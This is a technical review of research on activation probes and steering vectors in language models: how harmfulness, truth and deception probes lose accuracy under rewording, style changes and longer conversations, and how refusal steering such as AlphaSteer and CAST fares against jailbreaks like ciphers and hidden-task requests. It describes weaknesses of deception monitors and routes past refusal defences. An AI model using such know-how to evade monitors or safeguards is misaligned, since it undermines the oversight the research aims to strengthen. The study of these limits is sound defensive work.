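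In a more direct test, GPT-4o turned harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In 24 combinations of model and training data, the probes still flagged 63–92% of these rewrites as harmful. GPT-4o then rephrased the rewritten AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, keeping the harmless content but changing the sentence patterns. The share flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%. Since the content was harmless both times, the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

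The rewrites aren't perfect controls. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use harmless words that resemble the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and such odd phrases might look suspicious in themselves. Replacing the harmful words did bring some prompts below the threshold, so the probes were at least partly sensitive to them. Because Wang and colleagues rephrased only the harmless rewrites, the experiment doesn't show how often a rephrased harmful request would escape detection.

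Single words can also cause false positives in these probes. The probes flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set of questions like "How to kill a Python process" that contain alarming words.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the answers were correct for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets. The models can therefore identify harmful prompts that the probes miss. This doesn't prove that the activations the probes read already contained this information, because asking the question changes what the model computes, as the added instructions did in David and Fomin's experiments.

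### Probes retrained on typos, negations and translations

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* measures representation loss alone. Its authors altered true and false statements in several ways, then trained and tested new probes on each altered version:

- typos, with one to five random character errors per statement
- stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters
- negation, which reverses the label
- unusual word order, in the manner of the film character Yoda
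- machine translation into French and Spanish

The study compared these changes on one scale using perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to a statement's tokens. If a model assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of four tokens, the perplexity is 2. If a typo reduces one of these probabilities to 1/1,000, the perplexity rises to about 9.5. For OLMo 7B Instruct, whose training data are public, statements tended to have higher perplexity when their six-token sequences were rarer in those data (the correlation between perplexity and the logarithm of frequency was −0.69). Perplexity is therefore a useful but imperfect measure of unfamiliarity.

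The researchers fitted a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity. A negative slope means true and false statements become harder to separate as the text becomes less familiar. The table gives the slopes for a probe with three hidden layers on four datasets.

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
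| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had a similar slope on True-False, −0.46, starting from an AUROC of at least 0.96 on unaltered statements. Asking the model directly whether each statement was correct gave a slope of −0.64, so the loss isn't limited to probes.

The sizes of these slopes are hard to interpret. The paper calls them standardised, but with a single predictor a fully standardised slope equals the correlation, which can't be below −1, so they must be on a different scale. Each model also computes its own perplexities, so the steep slopes for the 70B model don't necessarily mean it loses more than a smaller model on the same text. The Gemma-3-4B slopes are all within two standard errors of zero, so this model is an exception to the paper's claim that the loss occurs regardless of the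 model.

Perplexity also fails to predict some of the losses. On True-False, translation made the classes much harder to separate on Llama-3.1-8B without measurably raising perplexity. By contrast, the high-stakes probes that Wiryadi tested on Indonesian translations lost only about 0.01 in AUROC without retraining. The effect of translation evidently depends on the property a probe detects. Familiar topics were not always safer either. US history questions had one of the lowest average perplexities among the MMLU topics but one of the steepest slopes, possibly because they include long passages.

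Negation changed neither perplexity nor AUROC. This helps explain why truth probes failed on negated statements in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments. A probe trained on negated statements can separate true from false, so the earlier probes failed mostly because they were trained on other kinds of statements.

However, retraining doesn't rule out every weakness of the probe. The researchers chose each layer by its results on unaltered statements, and another layer might have separated the altered ones better. Random typos also make the activations more varied, so a probe may need more examples to find the same direction. And a typo in a name can remove information anyone would need to judge the statement, so that the altered text doesn't fully keep its meaning.

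### Honest and deceptive answers in eight styles

A deception probe can fail when the style changes, even if the task stays the same. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, system prompts tell the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and the probes read the last token of the response. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new examples in a neutral style.

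Kumar then tested the probes on eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. The mean AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4B model and 0.485 on the 27B model. New probes trained on neutral text and four of the styles reached 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four.

The recovery on the 27B model implies that nearly all of the loss was transfer loss. A probe trained on none of the four test styles reached 0.983, so the representation loss in those styles can hardly exceed 0.02. The comparison is approximate because the lower averages cover all eight styles and the higher ones only four. The larger model's worse result also depended on the training data, since the difference between the models disappeared when the training styles were more varied.

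Kumar found that information about deception was spread over several directions. A probe restricted to one principal component had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, but five or more components recovered most of the signal. Training on neutral text can produce a probe that uses any of many combinations of these directions, including ones that a new style disrupts. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* describes a similar pattern across kinds of deception. The directions with the largest weights in its original probe seemed to encode surface features of the training source, and those that transferred a more abstract contrast between honesty and deception.

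Kumar also considered whether the probes simply measure the model's uncertainty about the next token. This is unlikely, because removing the part of the signal that uncertainty could explain changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. A more serious concern is that the labels come from the system prompt. In 29–41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model answered correctly despite the instruction to lie, so the probes may detect the instruction rather than the lie. The experiment shows that training on varied styles makes this signal robust to new styles, but not that training on varied lies would make it robust to new kinds of lie. Transfer between kinds of deception remained poor even when Kumar adjusted the layer.

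### Lies followed by more conversation

The position of a lie in a conversation can matter as much as its wording. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) placed 5,202 true and false statements at the end of three short conversation formats, then made longer versions by adding unrelated small talk after the statement. They gave these prepared conversations to Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B as input, rather than having the models write them.

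Probes trained on bare statements worked well on the short conversations and very poorly on the longer ones. Training on a short conversation format didn't fix this. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation of each format and topic before applying the probe, so a uniform shift in scores can't explain the failure. The subtraction also makes their results somewhat optimistic for real use, because an operator who receives a single conversation in a new format has no average to subtract.

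The probes read only the last token, which in longer conversations is part of the small talk. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens therefore ended every training and test conversation with the same instruction to consider truths and lies in it. This greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations in all three formats but slightly reduced transfer between short formats. An instruction to count letters helped less but was still better than no instruction, so part of the benefit seems to come from giving all conversations the same ending.

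Another possible remedy is for the monitor to score each statement as soon as it ends. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so a lie would get the same score in the short and long versions of a conversation. However, the monitor would need to store the score or act on it at that point, and it would miss a deception that becomes apparent only later.

### Two tests of rewording

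Two papers from 2026 tested probes on reworded text. Zolfaghari's *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* found AUROCs close to chance, while *The Confidence Manifold*, by Cho, Wu and colleagues, found little loss in performance. Both used questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, but the experiments have little else in common.

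| | Zolfaghari | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe distinguishes | Two fine-tuned versions of a model | Correct and incorrect answers in one model |
| What changes | The question's words or structure, or both through back-translation | A stock phrase before an otherwise unchanged answer |
| Models | Five, with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters | Qwen2-7B |
| Activations | Average over all tokens | Last token |
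| AUROC after rewording | 0.52–0.59 | 0.926 |

Zolfaghari fine-tuned one version of each model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong answers. Probes distinguished the two versions' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions, but did much worse on reworded ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.587 after swapping words, 0.593 after restructuring and 0.579 after translating into another language and back. The change in wording doesn't convincingly explain this drop, because all three kinds of rewording gave almost the same result, and the same probes reached 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU exam questions, which differ much more from the originals than a paraphrase does.

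A technical problem may explain the low scores. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment, and the fine-tuned models in the rewording test may differ from those in the main experiment. A probe that distinguishes one pair of models may not work on another pair. In a control experiment, probes distinguished between two models fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty, with an AUROC of about 0.99 or more, so fine-tuning strongly affects activations in ways that have nothing to do with the answers. Running the new models on the 106 test questions in their original wording would show how much of the drop comes from rewording.

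The test by Cho and colleagues is more reliable but also much easier. They added phrases such as "To be precise," and "Simply put," before each answer, then tested on questions absent from the training set. They report a 7.2% drop, but measure it from an AUROC of 0.998 on the training examples. Their usual AUROC for this model on new questions with unaltered answers was 0.94, so the added phrases may have lowered it by only about 0.01. The probe's input activation comes from the final words of each answer, which were unchanged. The result therefore shows that a probe can stay accurate when a stock phrase is added before the answer, but not that it would stay accurate if the answer were substantially reworded.

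Changing the source of the answers had a much larger effect. On multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, Cho and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.957 when the researchers supplied the answers and 0.688 when Qwen2-7B chose its own. Apart from any difference in style, the second task is harder because the model chose each of its own wrong answers over the alternatives, whereas it often would not have chosen the wrong answers it was given.

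### Narrow training data or unstable representations

Kumar's results most clearly support the explanation that narrow training data causes the failure, because new training examples alone restored detection in styles the probe had not seen. Cho and colleagues similarly found that probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a set of correct and fabricated answers, while probes trained on HaluEval reached at least 0.977. So the activations contained the information, but the original probes used the wrong directions.

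Training on several datasets together improved performance even on a dataset left out of training. For five instruction-tuned models, it raised the average AUROC on left-out datasets from 0.39–0.66 to 0.73–0.91. For three GPT-2 models, the gain was at most 0.05. The GPT-2 models are smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning.

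The false alarms that Wang and colleagues found also fit this diagnosis, because phrasing predicted the label in their training data. But they did not retrain probes on a mixture of harmful prompts and harmless rewrites, so they did not measure how much of the problem better data would solve. Natarajan and colleagues found that training instructions strongly affected their deception probes, which indirectly supports the diagnosis.

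The evidence for unstable representations comes mainly from *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, because its probes were trained on the altered text. Typos, stray punctuation and translation still reduced the separation between true and false statements in most models. More training examples or another layer might recover part of this loss, but more varied training data can't recover information that the activations lack. The negation result from the same experiments supports the other diagnosis, so both causes can affect truth probes, depending on how the input is changed.

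Each of Kumar's styles included both honest and deceptive examples, so a probe could not predict the label from style. Varied data may help less without this balance, as with Fomin's single-class datasets.

Developers can add typos to training text, translate it or change its style in advance, and most labels will still be correct. They can then train one probe on the original text and another on the altered text, and compare the two on the same altered test set. If the second probe does much better, more varied training data should help. If both do badly, trying a different layer or asking the model an added question is more promising. New kinds of lie are harder to prepare for, because developers can't produce them by rewording old ones.

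## Steering vectors applied to new prompts

A steering vector that fails on a new prompt can push the model's answer in the wrong direction, while a probe that fails gives a wrong score but leaves the answer unchanged. Most tests of steering use multiple-choice questions, because a model's preference between two answers is easy to measure.

### Scoring the effect on each prompt

Suppose a question has one answer that shows the target behaviour, y⁺, and one that doesn't, y⁻. Before choosing its next token, the model assigns every possible token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The model's preference for the behaviour on prompt x is

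m(x) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

and the effect of steering is

Δm(x) = m_steered(x) − m(x)

An increase of 2 in m multiplies the odds of y⁺ against y⁻ by e², or about 7.4, but it may not change the answer. If m was −5, it rises to −3, and y⁻ is still more likely.

A steering vector can have a positive mean effect even if it moves m in the wrong direction on many prompts. Suppose steering raises m by 2 on 60 of 100 prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 40. The mean effect is (60 × 2 − 40 × 1)/100 = +0.8, the same as for a vector that raises m by 0.8 on every prompt. Some researchers therefore also report the share of prompts on which Δm is negative.

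Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, multiply the vector by seven strengths λ from −1.5 to 1.5, average m over the prompts at each strength, and fit a straight line to the averages. They call its slope steerability. Because the fit includes negative strengths, the slope doesn't always show what happens when the vector is added. If subtracting the vector lowered m by 2 per unit of strength and adding it did nothing, the slope would still be 1.

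### Changed instructions

Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse how steering effects vary between individual prompts. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets, each about one behaviour, such as seeking power or accepting a change of goals.

Even on new questions from the same dataset, the effects of steering varied in size and sign. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on nearly half of the prompts. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when answer A showed the behaviour and others when answer B did, even though the training data contained equal numbers of both cases.

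The researchers then changed the instructions. For a dataset about whether the model thinks humans are watching it, they added "You believe you are being watched by humans" or the opposite statement, either to the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, or to the start of the user's message. In some tests, they trained a vector with one statement in the system prompt and tested it with the opposite one in the user's message.

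Vectors that worked well on familiar prompts usually worked on changed ones too. The rank correlation between steerability on familiar prompts and on changed ones was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. A rank correlation doesn't measure how much of the effect remains, since it would be 1 even if the new instructions halved every effect. Average steerability fell on the changed prompts, especially for Qwen, and the vectors for several behaviours generalised poorly.

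To measure the loss for one vector, Tan and colleagues compared it with a vector trained on the new kind of prompt. If v_A comes from prompts of kind A and v_B from prompts of kind B, then

relative steerability = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B)

where s(v, B) is the steerability of vector v on prompts of kind B. The ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved more differently under the two kinds of prompt. This is inconvenient, because people often want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show. But the correlations were only −0.26 on Llama and −0.46 on Qwen, so the difference in behaviour is a weak warning sign. The experiment also left the questions and their format unchanged, so it says little about new topics or free-form requests.

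### Two measurements of the training activations

Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769 on familiar prompts, so Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. To find out why, Braun examined the training activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets from the same collection.

Braun tested whether better training prompts would improve steering vectors. The usual method appends the answer to the question and records the activation at the answer. Braun compared this with six alternatives, which added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or both, with or without the appended answer. Vectors from all seven prompt types moved the average preference in the desired direction, but each type moved 29–43% of test prompts the wrong way, and none was consistently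 best.

Steering vectors trained on different prompt types often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they tended to work on the same datasets. Their effects on individual prompts were much less similar, and for some pairs of prompt types the effects were negatively correlated. Rewriting the training prompts may therefore change which prompts steering fails on without greatly reducing the number of failures.

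Braun found two better predictors of success. The first is how well the training differences agree. If δᵢ is the difference between the two activations for question i, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences, then

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ (δᵢ·v) / (‖δᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

The differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and their agreement is 0.95. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are the same length as the first two, but they average to (1, 0), and their agreement is 0.32.

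The second predictor is how well v separates the activations for the two answers. Braun projects all the training activations onto v and calculates

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the two groups and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. With means of 1 and −1, d′ is 4 if both standard deviations are 0.5, and 1 if both are 2.

Both predictors had statistically significant rank correlations with the mean effect and with the share of prompts that steering moved the wrong way. With 36 datasets, a correlation of about 0.33 is significant at the 5% level, so significance alone doesn't imply accurate predictions.

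The link between agreement and the mean effect is also partly automatic. As in the example, conflicting differences cancel out and leave a shorter vector, which gives a weaker push at the same λ. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. The link between agreement and wrong-way prompts is stronger evidence, because for a small push the sign of the effect depends on the vector's direction, not its length.

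Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues conclude in a shorter paper on this work, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. This fits the earlier first-order account, in which the effect of a fixed vector depends on a gradient that differs between prompts. Their conclusion is still an interpretation of correlations, as Braun acknowledges.

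Separation along some other direction is not a useful sign of steerability. Braun found directions that completely separated the two groups even in less steerable datasets, as expected with only 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions.

### Predicting failure before deployment

A developer can calculate agreement and d′ before deployment, since both need only the training activations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that similar measures of separation correlate with steerability across several model families. A low value is therefore a reason to consider another method. But each measure gives only one value per behaviour, so a developer can't use it to identify the 40 prompts in the earlier example that move the wrong way.

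Braun tested the predictors only on new questions in a familiar format. The predictors may also work on changed prompts, because steerability carried over well in the experiments by Tan and colleagues, but the two results don't guarantee this. If agreement had a rank correlation of 0.5 with steerability on familiar prompts, and steerability on familiar prompts had a correlation of 0.891 with steerability on changed prompts, agreement's correlation with steerability on changed prompts could still be as low as 0.05.

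Sometimes the training data may give no indication of whether a vector will work on new prompts. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make newer models, including Gemma-3 12B and Qwen-3.5 9B, acknowledge a cue in the prompt when they write out their reasoning. The size of the effect depended mainly on the test prompts. On Qwen, steering worked consistently only on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where vectors trained on any of the datasets worked. Some of these vectors had no effect on the dataset they were trained on, so anyone who tested them only on similar prompts would have wrongly rejected them. Tan and colleagues trained and tested each vector on the same behaviour, so they couldn't tell whether the training data or the test data made that behaviour steerable.

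Measuring how sensitive a model is to small disturbances at a given layer also helps in choosing where to steer. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Billa measured this sensitivity across 26 layers in five model families and found a correlation of −0.706 with steering effectiveness, so steering tended to work worse at more sensitive layers. Like the other two measures, sensitivity does not identify the prompts on which a vector will fail.

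### Other models, formats and tasks

A method developed on a few models may not work on others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested this with two methods meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. The first uses a function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms. The second uses a task vector, which is an activation taken from such a prompt and used to replace the activation on a new prompt.

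The tests covered 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which each method reached a given share of the model's accuracy when given five worked examples.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

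The figures are optimistic because Da Silva and colleagues took the best result over all layers and, in the second row, over many other settings too. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Tan and colleagues found that one layer per model suited most behaviours, but they used a different kind of vector and studied far fewer models.

Function vectors are also sensitive to the format and language of the prompts they are extracted from. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), they had the largest effects when extracted from open-ended English prompts like those in the test, but these effects often deteriorated when the vectors came from French or multiple-choice prompts. The paper's alternative, concept vectors, had smaller effects that persisted more often across these changes.

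Moving to a new task can weaken ordinary steering vectors too. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted vectors from examples of writing styles and used them to steer summaries and emails. Steering worked much better for some traits than for others, and its effects could shrink in the new tasks. Adding several vectors at once weakened each trait further.

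### Free-form text in new languages

A multiple-choice test scores a single token, so it can't show whether steered text is still readable. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had steered Gemma 2 models answer open-ended requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the target concept, its relevance to the request and its fluency. The researchers chose one steering strength for each method using English prompts, then kept it for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

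The table shows average changes from the unsteered 2B model in the same language. The trained vector is also fixed, but gradient descent finds it by making the model more likely to produce the training responses.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
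| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Trained vector | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The difference-of-means vector transferred perfectly to the new languages when scored on the concept alone, but its damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled.

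Yang and colleagues also combined the three scores for each answer. If C, I and F are its scores for concept, relevance and fluency, the combined score is

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three is zero. Calculating this for each answer avoids another misleading average. If half the answers expressed the concept in gibberish and the other half were fluent but lacked the concept, the average scores for concept and fluency could both be 1, but every answer would have a combined score of 0. On this measure, the difference-of-means vector kept 46% of its English improvement in the other languages, and prompting kept all of it.

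### Strength and text quality

Stronger steering usually produces more of the target behaviour and worse text. Yang and colleagues found this in both the 2B and 9B models they tested, although weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores slightly. Any steering method that produced more of the target concept than prompting did also caused more side effects overall.

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) found the same trade-off when steering the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries. The output often consisted of repeated toxic words at the steering strengths needed to override a model's safety training. Larger models responded more strongly to steering and lost less quality.

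How well steering works depends on the behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures. Across all behaviours, coherence scores averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

A steering strength that is safe for one system may be wrong for another. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), text stayed clear up to a strength of about 0.15 and got worse above that, while Tan and colleagues used strengths up to 1.5. These strengths aren't comparable, because the vectors differ in length and the effect depends on how many layers are steered.

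Standard tests can miss the point at which steering starts to degrade a model's text. When *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B towards extreme personas, the text lost coherence before the model's score on an instruction-following test dropped. Perplexity didn't reliably track the loss of coherence either. Coherence collapsed at lower steering strengths when amplifying a trait than when suppressing one.

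Steering can also make answers much longer. With one method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering towards compassion at high strengths lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, while steering towards honesty left the length stable. Developers therefore need to check the effect on length separately for each behaviour.

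Even for one behaviour, the best steering strength can differ between prompts. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests how much this matters by choosing a strength on calibration prompts and keeping it for every later test. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) instead uses a classifier to predict whether a strength is too low, suitable or too high for each prompt. The classifier bases its prediction on how the model's activations with and without steering differ during the first few generated tokens. Using these predictions to search for a strength gave nearly optimal results with a small fraction of the usual computation.

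This check can detect failures that a single measurement per behaviour would miss, but only after a prompt has arrived. The classifier is trained on examples of successful and failed steering, so its own accuracy could fall on unfamiliar prompts.

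## Learned steering maps and conditional steering on jailbreaks

A fixed refusal vector can stop nearly every jailbreak, but it also makes a model refuse harmless requests. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added such a vector to Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on seven kinds of jailbreak. The model's refusal rate on the jailbreaks rose from 48% to 100%, but it answered only 4% of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding questions, down from 92.4%. Several methods try to avoid refusing harmless requests by calculating a different change for each activation or by steering only under certain conditions.

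### Maps that match a target distribution

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, compare activations from texts without a concept, whose mean is μ₁, and texts with it, whose mean is μ₂. They proved that matching the two means is the smallest affine change that stops a linear classifier from separating the groups. A nonlinear classifier may still separate them, because the shift leaves the covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂ different. Their MiMiC map therefore matches the covariances as well. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, write this kind of map as

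T(h) = μ₂ + A(h − μ₁), where A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

If the covariances are equal, A leaves every vector unchanged and the map just adds μ₂ − μ₁, the usual difference-of-means vector.

With one-dimensional activations, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Suppose the first group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. Then T(h) = 2 + 3h. A fixed vector would add 2 to every activation, but this map adds 2 at h = 0, nothing at h = −1 and 10 at h = 4. The map can therefore make a very large change to a jailbreak's activation when it is far from the fitting data. Estimation error also grows with distance, as it does for any affine map.

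MiMiC also needs a lot of data, because the covariance of 4,096-dimensional activations has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Linear-AcT, from Rodriguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, fits only a scale ωⱼ and a shift βⱼ for each coordinate j:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ + λ(ωⱼhⱼ + βⱼ − hⱼ), with λ between 0 and 1

The map ignores correlations between coordinates. Rodriguez and colleagues note that it also depends entirely on the samples used to fit it. Keeping λ below 1 doesn't limit the size of the change, because the term in brackets can still grow with hⱼ.

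Singh et al. and Rodriguez et al. designed these maps to control concepts in general, such as toxicity. Sheng et al. designed AlphaSteer, a linear map, specifically to make models refuse jailbreaks.

### A map that leaves harmless activations alone

AlphaSteer changes an activation by

h′ = h + λBPh

where P and B are matrices fitted in two steps. The first step finds directions that the activations of harmless prompts barely use, and P keeps only the part of h that lies along them. If harmless activations had no component at all in these directions, Ph would be zero for each of them and steering would not change them. With thousands of prompts, few directions are completely unused, so Sheng and colleagues take the 60% that the harmless activations use least. On Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 2,458 of 4,096.

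The second step fits B so that the map adds roughly the refusal vector r to each harmful activation hᵢ. It minimises

Σᵢ ‖BPhᵢ − r‖² + α‖BP‖²

where the second term favours small matrices.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the second is always 0 for harmless training prompts and 2 for harmful ones. Ignoring the penalty, the map adds the refusal vector r multiplied by half the second number. It doesn't steer a jailbreak whose second number is 0, and it adds 3r to one whose second number is 6. It also adds half of r to a new kind of harmless prompt whose second number is 1. The guarantee for harmless prompts therefore covers only those that resemble the fitting data in the directions P keeps.

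Sheng and colleagues fitted P on 10,000 general instructions from Alpaca, 4,000 prompts from a dataset about when models should refuse, and 900 mathematics problems. They fitted B on 2,000 harmful prompts, half of them jailbreaks from JailbreakV-28K. For the test, they disguised 100 harmful questions from AdvBench with seven attack methods, including automatically generated suffixes, ciphers and requests hidden in tasks such as editing a table. They excluded these methods and questions from the fitting data.

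The table compares the unsteered model, the fixed refusal vector, AlphaSteer and conditional activation steering (CAST, described below). GPT-4o judged whether the models refused. GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Model | Method | Jailbreaks not refused, % | XSTest questions answered, % | GSM8K answers correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 52.0 | 92.4 | 81 |
| | Fixed vector | 0.0 | 4.0 | 65 |
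| | CAST | 19.4 | 90.0 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 8.1 | 91.2 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 79.4 | 97.2 | 96 |
| | Fixed vector | 0.0 | 71.6 | 1 |
| | CAST | 32.7 | 93.6 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 2.7 | 95.6 | 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 75.3 | 82.0 | 79 |
| | Fixed vector | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| | CAST | 27.0 | 76.4 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 1.8 | 79.2 | 79 |

AlphaSteer stopped most jailbreaks with little loss of ability, though on Llama 37% of the cipher prompts still got past it. The GSM8K math test used only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

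The map's fitting data included other jailbreaks, though not these attacks. AdvBench also supplied 420 of the harmful fitting prompts, so the test prompts differed from the fitting prompts more in how the request was disguised than in its subject. The fitting data included mathematics problems too, so the mathematics results come from a familiar kind of harmless prompt. XSTest is a better test of unfamiliar harmless prompts, where the losses were 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

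Llama fine-tuned to refuse, using the same amount of data as AlphaSteer, refused 68.6% of the jailbreaks, compared with 91.9% for AlphaSteer. The fine-tuned model's general answers also got worse.

### Switching steering on with a condition

CAST, which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, adds a fixed vector v only if an activation passes a test. It compares the activation h with its projection onto a condition vector c:

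h′ = h + f(s)αv, where s = cos(h, proj_c h)

The switch f(s) is 1 on one side of a threshold θ and 0 on the other. To find c, Lee and colleagues take the direction in which activations vary most across a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. They then search for the layer and threshold that best separate the two groups, and for whether the switch should be 1 above or below that threshold. Once a prompt meets the condition, steering stays on for the rest of the response.

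CAST is therefore a probe connected to a steering vector, and either part can cause errors. Suppose a model complies with 80% of jailbreaks, the condition detects 60% of them whether or not the model would comply, and steering always prevents compliance when it is on. Harmful compliance then falls to 0.4 × 80% = 32%. A better steering vector can't lower it further, because the remaining jailbreaks never trigger steering.

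Lee and colleagues fitted the condition on 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired with harmless instructions from Alpaca. They tested it on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions. The refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 45.8% to 90.7% for a Qwen 1.5 model and from 19.3% to 83.3% for Hermes 2 Pro. On harmless prompts it rose by only 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points. But the fitting and test prompts were of the same kinds, and the harmless ones all came from one dataset, so, as with Fomin's detectors, a condition could score well by detecting which source a prompt came from.

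The results of Sheng and colleagues support this concern. With CAST, the three models still refused many more jailbreaks than they did unsteered, but all three failed every mathematics problem. Sheng and colleagues think CAST's condition misclassified these problems as harmful prompts. The comparison may favour AlphaSteer, whose fitting data included mathematics. CAST's harmless examples came only from Alpaca if Sheng and colleagues followed the original recipe.

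The geometry of the condition suggests another possible cause. Lee and colleagues apply a squashing function to the projection in practice, but without it, s is the absolute cosine similarity between h and c:

s = |h·c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

On Hermes 2 Pro, the search produced a rule that turns steering on when s is *below* 0.048. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions meets this condition about 99.8% of the time. Real activations aren't random, but a rule like this would make the model refuse prompts that have nothing to do with c, including harmless ones unlike any in the fitting data. A rule that steered above a threshold would normally leave such prompts unaffected.

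### Capping a projection

Activation capping also leaves some activations alone, but the size of its change varies. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how chat models drift from their usual helpful-assistant character. They asked models to play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. Subtracting the mean activation of the fully role-played characters from that of the default assistant gives a direction v, the Assistant Axis. If v has length 1, capping changes an activation to

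h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

With τ = 5, an activation whose projection h·v is 8 stays the same, while one whose projection is 2 moves by 3v, which raises its projection to 5.

Lu and colleagues set the cap, τ, at the 25th percentile of projections from their role-play and default responses, which was close to the assistant's average projection. The cap therefore also changes ordinary assistant activations that fall below τ, each by the amount it falls short.

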